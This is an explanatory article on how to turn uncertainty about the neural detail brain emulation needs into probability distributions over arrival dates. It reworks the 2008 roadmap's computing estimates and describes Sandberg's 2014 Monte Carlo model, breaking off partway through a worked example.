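# From uncertainty about neural detail to probability distributions over brain emulation dates

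## How a computing requirement becomes a date

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology that would reproduce a brain's behaviour by modelling its internal causal dynamics on a computer at a chosen level of detail. Its builders would scan a particular brain and turn the scan into software that, run on a large computer, should behave in essentially the way the original brain did. Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal, and nobody knows how fine the detail would have to be. The candidate levels differ in the computing power they require by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Forecasters have dealt with this uncertainty by converting each candidate requirement into a calendar year, which takes one line of algebra.

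### Emulation and its levels of detail

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation need only match a system's outward results, while an emulation matches them by following the same rule from one internal state to the next. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it has none.

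Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range expected of the original brain under the same noise. It need not match the original exactly, because brains are noisy and even three connected neurons can behave chaotically and amplify tiny differences.

On their account, the builders would need an inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but little insight into how the brain produces thought. The level of detail, meaning the finest kind of component that the model simulates, determines which parts belong in the inventory. The roadmap has a table of eleven levels, but the argument relies mostly on three broad ones.

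A spiking model treats each neuron as a single unit that sums its inputs and fires. The simplest common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, represents the cell's voltage as one number, which rises with input, decays otherwise, and resets once it crosses a threshold and the neuron fires. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating it takes 4 to 40 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) per neuron per millisecond. The model leaves out the cell's shape and its ion channels, the pores through which current flows.

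A compartmental model divides each neuron into electrically distinct pieces, each with its own voltage and ion channels. Modellers treat each piece as a small circuit, with a capacitor for the membrane and a variable resistor for each type of channel. In heavily branching cells the pieces have to be about 10 micrometres long or shorter. Modellers divide neurons this way because inputs interact in the branches, so parts of one cell can act as small networks of their own. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating one compartment takes about as much computation as simulating a whole neuron as a single unit, so the compartmental model takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much.

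A molecular model also tracks the concentrations or states of metabolites, proteins or single molecules. About 200 chemical species are involved in strengthening and weakening synapses, the junctions between neurons, over periods from less than a millisecond to weeks. Much of that chemistry may consist of redundant ways to perform a few core functions. If so, a model could represent it with a handful of variables per synapse.

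Whether a simplified model can replace a detailed one depends on scale separation, which holds when finer detail can be summarised without changing the behaviour of interest. Lasers and computers both have it. Physicists can predict how a laser's light modes grow and decay without following each atom, and one can copy a computer's logic bit by bit without modelling the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluid lacks it, so one cannot predict the large scale without simulating the small scale too. Hillerbrand argues in *Explanation Via Micro-reduction* (2015) that scientists can derive quantities such as temperature or pressure from a microscopic description only where the scales separate.

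For brains, then, the sufficient model that needs the least computation is the one at the level where the separation occurs. Sandberg writes in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) that a finer model gains no fidelity and a coarser one lacks relevant functions. The separation might occur at the synapse, with a simple rule replacing the chemistry, or between single molecules and their concentrations. If there is no separation, emulation is infeasible. Zanichelli and colleagues call the choice of essential variables a strictly empirical question, and it remains open. The first emulation might also need more detail than later ones, because its builders would not yet know what they could safely leave out.

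### The hardware date

Each level of detail implies a required computing speed, C, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). C is the number of components, times the number of operations needed to update each one, times the number of updates per second.

The date also depends on how much computing the available money can buy. Let P be price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys today, and B the budget. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks P in inflation-adjusted dollars, which a long forecast needs so that a million dollars means the same thing in 2050 as now. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows computing trends, lists Nvidia's H200 chip at 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and estimates that buyers paid about $26,000 for chips of that line in 2025. That is roughly 2.6 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar,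 excluding the cost of the server.

Suppose price-performance keeps growing exponentially, and call the number of years in which it grows tenfold the decade time, D. After t − t0 years a dollar buys P · 10^((t − t0)/D), and the budget buys B times that. Setting this equal to C and solving for t gives the hardware date, the first year in which the budget buys the required speed:

t = t0 + D · log10(C / (P · B))

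The fraction, or shortfall, is how many times larger the requirement is than the computing power the money buys now. A million dollars at the H200 rate buys 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If the requirement were 10^18 FLOP/s, the shortfall would be about 390, or 2.6 orders of magnitude. With a decade time of seven years, the wait would be 18 years.

Because the date depends on the logarithm of C, even a large error in C shifts it only modestly. Sandberg and Bostrom put D at 3.7 years based on supercomputer prices and 6.4 years based on commodity computers. Doubling the requirement delays the date by 0.3D, or about one year at the first figure and two at the second. Multiplying it by a thousand delays the date by 3D, or 11 and 19 years. A project with a billion dollars instead of a million would reach the date earlier by the same 3D, as would one that accepted an emulation running a thousand times slower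 than life, which needs only a thousandth of the computing speed.

The decade time therefore matters as much as the requirement, and estimates of it vary. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 graphics processors (GPUs), the parallel chips on which most AI work runs, released between 2006 and 2021. Their price-performance took 8.2 years to grow tenfold, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.5 to 9.0, while the subset popular in machine learning took 6.9 years. In a newer Epoch AI series, weighted by spending on AI chips from 2023 to 2025, price-performance grew 49% a year, which implies a decade time of 5.8 years, or between 4.5 and 7.5 across the stated 90% interval.

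| Trend | Decade time (years) | Delay from a thousandfold higher requirement (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer price-performance, Sandberg and Bostrom | 3.7 | 11 |
| AI chips bought 2023–2025, Epoch AI | 5.8 | 17 |
| Commodity computers, Sandberg and Bostrom | 6.4 | 19 |
| Machine-learning GPUs 2006–2021, Epoch AI | 6.9 | 21 |
| All GPUs 2006–2021, Epoch AI | 8.2 | 25 |

The 5.8-year figure is probably too optimistic for emulation. Epoch AI measured it in bit-operations, which include the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips now favour. On that measure, a dollar buys 2.3 times as much on Nvidia's GB300 as on the older line, but in 32-bit arithmetic the newer Blackwell Ultra chip is only about a fifth faster than the H200. Neuron models that need 32-bit precision would miss most of the gain. All these figures are also based on peak speeds. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that memory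 and the links between chips now limit mammal-sized simulations more than raw speed does. If so, a date based on FLOP/s alone will be too early.

### From uncertain detail to uncertain years

Nobody knows C, so a forecaster has to spread probability over its possible values. Write x for log10 C and f(x) for the probability density over x, the probability per order of magnitude. The formula stretches each order of magnitude into D years. The same probability then covers D times as much ground, so the density over dates is

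g(t) = f(x) / D

where x is the requirement that the budget can just meet in year t.

Someone might think C could lie anywhere within nine orders of magnitude and have no reason to favour one part of the range. With D = 7, the nine orders become 63 years, each with a probability of 1/63, or about 1.6%. If hardware improved faster, at D = 3.7, the same uncertainty about C would cover only 33 years, each with a probability of about 3%. Faster hardware growth concentrates the probability in fewer years, even though nothing about the brain has changed.

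The dates also depend on how much computing the budget buys today. If the budget already covers the lowest two of the nine orders of magnitude, 22% of the probability falls on requirements that today's hardware meets, and the remaining 78% is spread over 49 years.

When computing grows unevenly, more of the probability falls in the years when it passes through orders of magnitude quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the intellectual range of a person, in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Koene reprints the passage in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (2024). Aschenbrenner had once thought that ignorance about what AGI requires should spread its date over a long period. He later decided that the uncertainty should be spread over orders of magnitude of effective computing, and that the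 world is moving through these quickly. He expected about ten in the 2020s, against 1 to 1.5 per decade under Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement. Rising spending, specialised chips and better algorithms drive this growth, and he regards much of the gain as available only once. He therefore concludes that AGI comes this decade "or bust", with slow progress after the early 2030s.

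Randal Koene, who took part in the Oxford workshop, is interested in the "bust", a scenario in which computing clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion do not produce AGI. He argues that further scaling would then be unlikely to be worthwhile, and progress would depend on new ideas about algorithms, which may have to come from the brain. He therefore recommends working on whole brain emulation now as a hedge. He prefers it to neuroscience in general because he thinks what matters is how different brain regions combine their methods, and because scans of one particular brain let researchers check a model against the actual circuit.

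In his essay, Koene argues for working on emulation but gives no date for it. The density argument carries over from AGI to emulation, but Aschenbrenner's speed does not. With the level of detail and the budget fixed, an emulation project gains only from cheaper hardware, and a tenfold gain every 5.8 years amounts to 1.7 orders of magnitude per decade, far short of ten. Larger budgets or better simulation methods could add to that, but the funding has not yet arrived. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

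### Hardware date, arrival date and "if it ever arrives"

Besides a fast enough computer and a project able to pay for it, Sandberg requires a scanner that can capture at least one human brain at the necessary resolution, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. Emulation arrives in the first year when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all sufficient, which is the latest of their three dates. The hardware date is therefore a lower bound on the arrival date.

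Emulation by a given year can be much less likely than any one of the advances it requires. If hardware, scanning and neuroscience each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by some year, the chance that all three were ready would be 12.5%. In practice they share causes such as funding, which raises the joint chance somewhat.

Forecasts also differ in whether they include the possibility that emulation never succeeds. A conditional distribution leaves it out. Sandberg's headline forecast is conditional, giving emulation a 50% chance of arriving before 2064 "if it ever arrives". He thought the probability that a key assumption is false, such as the assumption that brain activity is computable, could not be estimated, so he left it out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) omits the condition, reporting an approximately 50% probability of emulation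 by 2064 and citing the 2008 roadmap as the source.

The unconditional probability of emulation by a given year is the probability conditional on eventual success, multiplied by the chance of eventual success. If that chance is 60%, a 50% conditional probability by 2064 becomes 30%. The unconditional median is then the year when the conditional probability reaches 83%, which may be decades later. If the chance of eventual success is below 50%, there is no median year, because the unconditional probability never reaches 50%.

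### Two ways to build the distribution

The computing requirement is one of several uncertain inputs, along with budget, decade time, scanning and neuroscience. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the modeller chooses a distribution for each input, and a program repeatedly draws one value from each and records the resulting date. After many thousands of rounds, the share of recorded dates before 2060 estimates the probability of arrival before 2060. Some rounds may yield no date, for instance when the computing trend levels off below the requirement. Counting those as "never" gives an unconditional result, and discarding them gives a result conditional on arrival. The results are no more reliable than the inputs. Sandberg describes his own model as in many ways a convolution (a blending) of his own guesses, and says its merit is that readers can see what follows from those guesses and change them.

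In a weighted mixture, the forecaster gives each level of detail, or "tier", a probability of being the one that suffices, and works out a separate date distribution for each tier. The overall chance of arrival by a given year is the weighted sum of the tiers' chances. In an invented example, spiking models get a weight of 30%, compartmental models 50% and molecular models 20%, and the chances of arrival by some year are 90%, 40% and 5% if the respective tier is the right one. The overall chance is then 27 + 20 + 1, or 48%. Moving ten points of weight from spiking to molecular models would lower it to 39.5%, so readers who disagree with the weights can see how much their own would change the result. If the tiers' dates lie decades apart, the combined distribution has separate humps, and its median can fall between them, in a year that no tier makes likely.

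## The 2008 roadmap: a date for every level of detail

A weighted forecast needs a computing requirement, a date and a weight for every level of detail. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom provided the requirements and dates but not the weights. Their report grew out of a two-day workshop in May 2007, to which the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford invited specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology. For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time. They then estimated the first year in which a million dollars would buy that much, assuming that "Moore's law continues unchanged".

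### The eleven levels

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted the scale from John Fiala, one of the participants. Level 1 represents thought as high-level information processing, as classic AI does. Level 2 connects whole brain regions as functional modules, and level 3 follows the average activity of populations of neurons. From level 4 on, each level adds finer detail to the one before it.

Level 4 is the spiking model, with firing neurons and synapses that change. Level 5, called electrophysiology, is the compartmental model. Levels 6 to 10 are molecular models. Level 6 adds the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters, level 7 adds protein concentrations and gene expression, and level 8 adds the states of protein complexes. Level 9 adds the complexes' locations in the cell, and level 10 tracks individual molecules. Level 11 would model quantum interactions within and between molecules.

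The computing load rises steeply as models become more detailed, but the understanding a modeller needs tends to fall. Physicists know basic mechanics well, while nobody can yet write down everything that a brain area computes. A coarse model therefore has an early hardware date, but the neuroscience it depends on may arrive last.

### From a count of parts to FLOP/s

To estimate the computing power needed for level 5, for example, Sandberg and Bostrom start with 10^11 neurons and allow about 10^4 compartments for each, roughly one per synapse, which makes 10^15 compartments. Updating one compartment takes about 10^3 operations, the same as for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the standard description of how ion channels open and close with voltage. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, or 10^4 steps per second. Multiplying 10^15 by 10^3 and by 10^4 gives 10^22 FLOP/s.

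At level 6 they count 10^16 compartments with 100 metabolites each, keep the same time step and computation per variable, and get a requirement of 10^25. At level 10 they count 10^25 molecules and shrink the time step to a millionth of a nanosecond, which raises the requirement to 10^43. The years below are the ones they gave for a $1 million budget, the first based on price trends for ordinary computers and the second on trends for supercomputers. They put question marks against levels 1 and 2, and level 11 would need a quantum computer.

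| Level | Parts counted | Operations per part per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Commodity date | Supercomputer date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Neuron populations | 10^13 | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4. Spiking network | 10^15 | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
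| 7. Proteome | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

Sandberg and Bostrom call these estimates "quite debatable" but think this matters little, since an extra order of magnitude adds only about five years. The three numbers for level 4 multiply to 10^19, but the printed total is 10^18, and the printed dates follow from that total. Using 10^19 would move the commodity date from 2042 to 2049.

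The level 4 estimate may also be too high because it assumes that the computer updates all 10^15 connections every millisecond, whether or not a signal arrives. Elsewhere, the report gives a less demanding rule that updates each neuron at every step but each synapse only when a spike reaches it. With 10^11 neurons, a step of a tenth of a millisecond, 10^4 synapses per neuron and one spike per neuron per second, that makes 10^15 neuron updates and 10^15 spike deliveries every second. At ten operations each, the total is 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the same as Ray Kurzweil's 1999 estimate, which the report lists in an appendix. That figure would bring the commodity date forward to 2032. So even assuming a spiking model is enough, the report supports any date between 2032 and 2049.

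The table gives the cost of level 5 as 10^3 operations per compartment per millisecond, which works out to 10^21 FLOP/s. The table's total is ten times higher, as if a second had 10^4 milliseconds. The appendix gives a third figure for much the same model, 1.2 × 10^18, which seems to leave out the conversion from milliseconds to seconds.

One of the simulations in the report offers a check. In 2006 Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million neurons of six compartments each, joined by 11 billion synapses, on a machine with a nominal speed of 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. One second of brain activity took 5,942 seconds to compute, or about 6 million operations per synapse per simulated second. At the same rate, 10^15 synapses would need 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The comparison is rough, because the simulation used far fewer compartments per neuron than level 5 assumes and nominal speed overstates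 the work a computer does, but it favours the larger figures rather than 10^18.

Better mathematics could still lower the computing requirements. Eugene Izhikevich's simplified neuron model reproduces as many firing patterns as the Hodgkin-Huxley equations with about a hundredth of the computation. Sandberg and Bostrom think that similar simplifications might work for parts of neurons, and a hundredfold reduction would bring the dates forward by about 13 years on the commodity hardware trend. But they assume that simulations will grow only as fast as hardware does.

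### Recalculating the dates

For the commodity trend, Sandberg and Bostrom used a historical dataset of processor prices and speeds, measured in instructions per second and adjusted to 2007 dollars. Instructions per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years. Floating-point speed rose a little more slowly than instruction speed, which they express with an exponent of 0.88. The FLOP/s that a dollar buys in year t is then

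2.33 × 10^6 · 10^(0.88 (t − 2007) / 5.6)

and the effective decade time is 5.6 / 0.88, or 6.4 years. For supercomputers the formula is

10.26 × 10^6 · 10^((t − 2008) / 3.7)

Its starting value comes from Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that reached 1.026 petaflops (1.026 × 10^15 FLOP/s) in 2008 and cost about $100 million.

On the commodity trend, a million dollars bought 2.33 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 2007, which was 9.63 orders of magnitude less than level 5 requires. At 6.36 years per order of magnitude, closing that gap takes 61.3 years, until 2068. The same calculation for the other levels reproduces every date in the commodity column, provided one drops the fraction of a year instead of rounding.

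The printed dates in the supercomputer column, however, do not match its $1 million heading. At Roadrunner's price, a million dollars bought 1.026 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is 8.99 orders of magnitude short of the level 5 requirement and gives a date of 2041 instead of 2033. Every recalculated date is 7.4 years later than the printed one, which corresponds to two orders of magnitude at 3.7 years each. Starting from the whole of Roadrunner reproduces all eight printed dates, and the column's first entry, 2008, has a footnote about Roadrunner. The dates under the $1 million heading are therefore almost certainly dates for $100 million.

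| Level | Supercomputer date as printed | Recalculated, $1 million | Recalculated, $1 billion | Commodity date, $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2019 | 2026 | 2015 | 2023 |
| 5 | 2033 | 2041 | 2030 | 2049 |
| 6 | 2044 | 2052 | 2041 | 2068 |
| 7 | 2048 | 2056 | 2044 | 2074 |
| 8 | 2052 | 2059 | 2048 | 2081 |
| 9 | 2063 | 2070 | 2059 | 2100 |
| 10 | 2111 | 2118 | 2107 | 2182 |

The last two columns use Sandberg and Bostrom's scenario of a "Manhattan project" that spends $1 billion. A thousand times the budget brings every date forward by three decade times, so Sandberg and Bostrom subtract 19.1 years on the commodity trend and 11.1 on the supercomputer trend. Both shifts are right for a thousandfold increase, but the supercomputer column already assumes a budget of $100 million, so subtracting 11.1 years from its printed date for level 5 gives 2022, which is eight years too early.

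The 2008 roadmap concluded overall that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are enough. The recalculated supercomputer date of 2041 still supports that. On the commodity trend, a date before mid-century requires a budget of a billion dollars, which gives 2049.

The growth rate is also uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom put the time for instructions per dollar to grow tenfold between 3.5 and 8.7 years, because growth was slow in the 1970s and 1980s and fast afterwards. Those two values put the commodity date for level 5 at 2045 and 2102. This 57-year gap is wider than the 45 years between levels 4 and 6, so a forecast that accounts only for uncertainty about the level of detail will be too narrow.

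It is doubtful that the trend can continue far enough to reach the finer levels. A 2004 study cited in the roadmap estimated that heat would limit massively parallel machines to between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s, and level 5 and every finer level need more. The roadmap lists possible successors to today's semiconductors, such as optical and superconducting logic, and argues that computing has already survived several changes of technology. But level 10 would require 10^43 FLOP/s. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a computer that erased one bit per operation would give off about 3 × 10^22 watts at that speed, more than 100,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Unless the computer could avoid erasing bits, the 2201 date is only an extrapolation of the trend.

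### Testing the trends against hardware sold in 2026

The two formulas differed by a factor of about three in 2008, but for 2026 they differ by a factor of more than 300. A dollar should then buy 2.3 × 10^9 FLOP/s on the commodity trend and 7.5 × 10^11 on the supercomputer trend.

At Epoch AI's estimated 2025 price, Nvidia's H200 chip delivers about 2.6 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic. The formulas use 2007 dollars, and US consumer prices have risen by a little over half since then, so the comparable figure is closer to 4 × 10^9. That is within a factor of two of the commodity trend and around 200 times below the supercomputer trend. The price covers only the chip, and a complete machine would deliver somewhat less per dollar.

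The result is similar for a whole supercomputer. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and one of two in a $1 billion deal. It has over 4,000 graphics chips and runs at 317 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic. If Lux accounts for half the money, a dollar bought 6 × 10^8 FLOP/s. If it cost only $100 million, as Roadrunner did, a dollar bought 3 × 10^9. To match the supercomputer trend, Lux would have had to cost about $420,000.

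Low-precision arithmetic narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Our World in Data notes that AI training mostly uses number formats shorter and faster than 32 bits. Epoch AI accounts for this by counting bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the bits in each number. The average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, or about 1.8 × 10^11 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. That is still a quarter of what the supercomputer formula gives. The best chip in the data, one of Google's own, reaches 4.5 × 10^11 per dollar, but that figure uses the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, not what a customer would pay.

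It is also unclear whether 8-bit numbers are precise enough to simulate a neuron. They can represent only 256 values, so over a voltage range of 100 millivolts each step would be about 0.4 millivolts. A model that advances a tenth of a millisecond at a time has to add up voltage changes much smaller than that.

Even in bit-operations, speed per dollar grew more slowly on average than the supercomputer rate of tenfold every 3.7 years, or 86% a year. Epoch AI found that it roughly doubled each year once Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate spending, but it had been nearly flat until mid-2024, and the upper end of the interval for annual growth from 2023 to 2025 is 66%. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016, whereas nine years at the supercomputer rate would have made it about 270 times as cost-effective.

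The commodity trend has therefore held, but the supercomputer trend has not. This is partly because of how Sandberg and Bostrom arrived at 3.7 years. They had no series of supercomputer prices, so they took the growth in speed from 1993 to 2008 of the machines on the TOP500 list, which ranks the 500 fastest computers on a test called Linpack, and applied it to speed per dollar. But as they note, the machines were also getting faster because each one had more processors. A computer with ten times the processors at ten times the price is faster but no cheaper per operation.

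Even supercomputer speeds fell below the projected trend. The report also projects the speed of the 500th-fastest machine, starting at 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 2008 and growing tenfold every 3.92 years. The report prints the units as FLOPS, but its figure only makes sense in millions of FLOPS. The projection for 2026 is about 350 petaflops, but TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) puts the actual entry level in June at 2.66 petaflops, which implies tenfold growth every 7.3 years.

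In June, TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) announced that a Chinese machine now leads the list. It runs at 2.198 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 FLOP/s), about 2,100 times Roadrunner's speed, so the top speed has grown tenfold every 5.4 years. If it had grown tenfold every 3.7 years, the leader would now run at about 75 exaflops.

Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes the recent slowdown to most new hardware going to AI data centres. Only 27 new machines joined the November list, the fewest since it began in 1993. A 350-petaflop machine would be last on the list if the 2008 trend had held, but it would now rank just above the 12th. The slowdown matters for a project that hopes to borrow a publicly funded supercomputer instead of buying its own chips. On the 2008 formula, the 500th machine would reach the 10^18 FLOP/s of level 4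 in 2027. At the rate since 2008, it would do so in about 2045, close to the commodity date of 2042.

The success of the commodity formula also needs qualifying, because the formula began with ordinary processors and now matches a specialised graphics chip. In 2008 some people already valued consumer graphics chips at about $0.20 per billion FLOP/s, according to a footnote in the roadmap. That is 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar, more than the H200 offers today in 32-bit arithmetic, even after adjusting for inflation. Data-centre chips carry high margins, and their makers have put much of the progress into low-precision speed and memory. So the formula gives the right level for 2026, but its 6.4-year decade time is weaker evidence about the next twenty years than the close match suggests.

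### Memory

Emulation software also needs memory to hold the state of the brain while it runs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 8,000 terabytes for level 4, based on 8 bytes for each of 10^15 connections, and 10,000 terabytes for level 5. Memory per dollar was growing tenfold every 4.8 years, so they expected a million dollars to buy enough for either level by 2019, for level 6 by 2029, and for level 10 by 2069. These dates are earlier than most of the processing dates, so treating them as dates for emulation would be too optimistic by 15 years or more at level 6.

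The memory forecast was also too optimistic. Lux cost far more than a million dollars, yet in 2026 its graphics chips hold 1.1 petabytes, a seventh of what level 4 needs. In 64-bit arithmetic, it has about a third of the speed that level 4 needs, so it falls further short on memory than on processing.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected that updating everything in storage would take longer and longer, because the time needed to fetch data from memory improved tenfold only every 19 years. They suggested spreading an emulation over more processors, each with its own memory. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found the same difficulty in practice, naming memory and the links between chips as the main limits on large simulations.

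### Dates without probabilities

Reading a date from the commodity column requires choosing a level of detail. At the workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled participants on how much detail an emulation would need, and the consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6. Two participants had more faith in high-level models. Two others thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at least at first, although mature emulations could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala argued that an emulation needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture all the effects of ion channels, chemical signalling within cells and randomness at synapses. Others argued for at least level 5.

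The poll was small, and the roadmap thanks 13 participants by name. They had accepted an invitation to a workshop on brain emulation, so they were probably more hopeful about it than neuroscientists in general. The questions were about biology, and participants didn't have to say how confident they were in their answers.

On the commodity trend, the consensus range runs from 2042 to 2087. The levels named by the two most cautious participants give 2100 and 2119. If those participants were right, their dates apply to the first emulations, however cheap later ones become.

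The table assigns no weights to the levels of detail, so it cannot give a median or a chance of emulation by any particular year. The "50% by 2064" that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* credits to the 2008 roadmap therefore cannot have come from there. The choice of weights can change the median by decades. If one of levels 4, 5 and 6 must be right and hardware is the only obstacle, equal weights give a median commodity date of 2068. A 51% weight on level 4 gives 2042, and a 51% weight on level 6 gives 2087.

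Even a correct row gives only a lower bound on the arrival date. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so the table implies that emulating a mouse at level 4 takes 10^15 FLOP/s, which a million dollars would buy by 2023. A million dollars now buys more than twice that speed, yet nobody has emulated a mouse. Sandberg's later model included scanning and neuroscience as well as hardware, and it drew the level of detail at random because the roadmap had not assigned probabilities to the levels.

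## The 2014 Monte Carlo model

Sandberg wrote a program that picks a level of detail, a budget, a future path for computer prices and the lengths of two research efforts, and calculates the year in which emulation would arrive. He ran it 100,000 times. In half of the runs in which emulation arrives, it arrives before 2064. That date depends heavily on the shape of the curve he used to extend the price trend. With another curve, which he tried in an appendix, the median is 2115.

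Sandberg published the model as a working paper of the Future of Humanity Institute and described it as a first tool for thinking about the subject. Few comparable models have appeared since. Sandberg and the other organisers of Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) knew of no comprehensive evaluation of brain emulation after the 2008 roadmap.

### What each run draws

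| Quantity | How a run sets it |
|---|---|
| Level of detail, R | Normal distribution, mean on the detailed side of level 5, spread of one level |
| Required speed, C | The 2008 requirement for level R |
| Budget, B | log10 B uniform between 6 and 9, which is $1 million to $1 billion |
| Speed per dollar in year t, M(t) | S-shaped curve, fitted to a random resample of historical data |
| Hardware date | First year in which M(t) · B ≥ C |
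| Start of large-scale research, S | Uniform over the 30 years after 2014 |
| Scanning date | S plus a delay with mean 10 years and standard deviation 10 |
| Neuroscience date | S plus a delay with standard deviation 30 years |
| Arrival date | Latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates |

Sandberg based the level of detail on the 2007 workshop poll, which had favoured levels 4 to 6. He put the mean "somewhere on the detailed electrophysiology side", so presumably between levels 5 and 6. If the mean is 5.5 and the program rounds each draw to the nearest level, levels 5 and 6 each come up in 34% of runs, levels 4 and 7 in 14% each, and levels 3 and 8 in 2% each.

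This spread is smooth across levels but not across computing requirements, because the roadmap's levels are unevenly spaced. Level 5 needs 10,000 times the speed of level 4, and level 6 needs 1,000 times the speed of level 5, but levels 7 and 8 each add only a factor of ten. A draw one level coarser than electrophysiology therefore reduces the computing requirement by the same factor as a draw two levels finer increases it. No run needs 10^20 FLOP/s, although a compartmental model with 100 compartments per neuron instead of 10,000 would. The spread of one level amounts to nearly three orders of magnitude in computing requirements, or about 18 years on the commodity trend.

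Under the same assumptions, only about 2% of runs draw level 8 or finer. Yet two members of the small workshop group, a far larger share than 2%, had thought that the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. Level 10, which tracks single molecules, would come up about three times in 100,000 runs. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that emulation is infeasible because it would need the molecular level. Giving Jones a 10% chance of being right would cut every probability in the model by a tenth.

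A budget is as likely to fall between $1 million and $10 million as between $100 million and $1 billion, and the median is about $32 million. The budget covers only the computer. Sandberg suggests adding limits on scanning budgets and using real data on research funding, but did neither. He also keeps the range fixed over time, so spending cannot exceed $1 billion even in 2100.

The hardware curves come from data that Koh and Magee compiled in 2006 on the progress of information technology. For each run, the program draws as many data points as the set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some points appear twice and others drop out. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the sample. On a logarithmic scale such a curve has the form

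log10 M(t) = a + b / (1 + e^(−c(t − m)))

where a sets the floor from which computing started, a + b the ceiling it approaches, m the year of fastest growth and c the steepness. Sandberg chose this shape because physical limits must slow the trend eventually.

Each resample gives a slightly different fit, and small differences in the past grow enormous later. By 2100, the 90% interval for computing power per dollar spans 37 orders of magnitude, from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The top of that range is physically impossible. According to a calculation that Sandberg cites, a computer that used single atoms as bits could perform at most about 10^40 operations per second per kilogram, so a dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of it. Sandberg included physical limits through the shape of the curve but never checked individual curves against them.

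The scanning delay reflects Sandberg's view that building a scanner is mostly engineering, on the scale of the project that sequenced the human genome. When the program draws a negative delay, which happens about 16% of the time, it drops the minus sign. Neuroscience was harder to estimate because its pace depends on funding, luck and whether the chosen methods suit the brain. Sandberg doubts that anyone can predict that pace in advance, since by the time researchers know which projects it resembles, the comparison will come too late to be useful. He used a 30-year spread to express this uncertainty.

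Both delays are counted from the same starting year, when research moves from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. The 2014 model places that year between 2014 and 2044, with a midpoint of 2029. If the shift has not happened by late 2026, the midpoint of the remaining window is 2035, and the scanning and neuroscience dates should be about six years later.

Taking the latest of only three dates is also optimistic, because emulation may have other requirements. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, objects that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies that emulation depends on, and that a slow one among the rest could delay it. Adding a requirement can only delay the predicted arrival. For example, if the model gives a 50% chance of emulation by 2064, an independent fourth requirement with a 70% chance of being met by then would cut this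 to 35%.

### One run worked by hand

An invented run shows how the parts combine. The program draws a level of 6.2, which rounds to level 6 and needs 10^25 FLOP/s. It draws a budget of $50 million, so the project has to wait until a dollar buys 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The resampled data produce the curve

log10 M(t) = −5 + 25 / (1 + e^(−0.04(t − 2014)))

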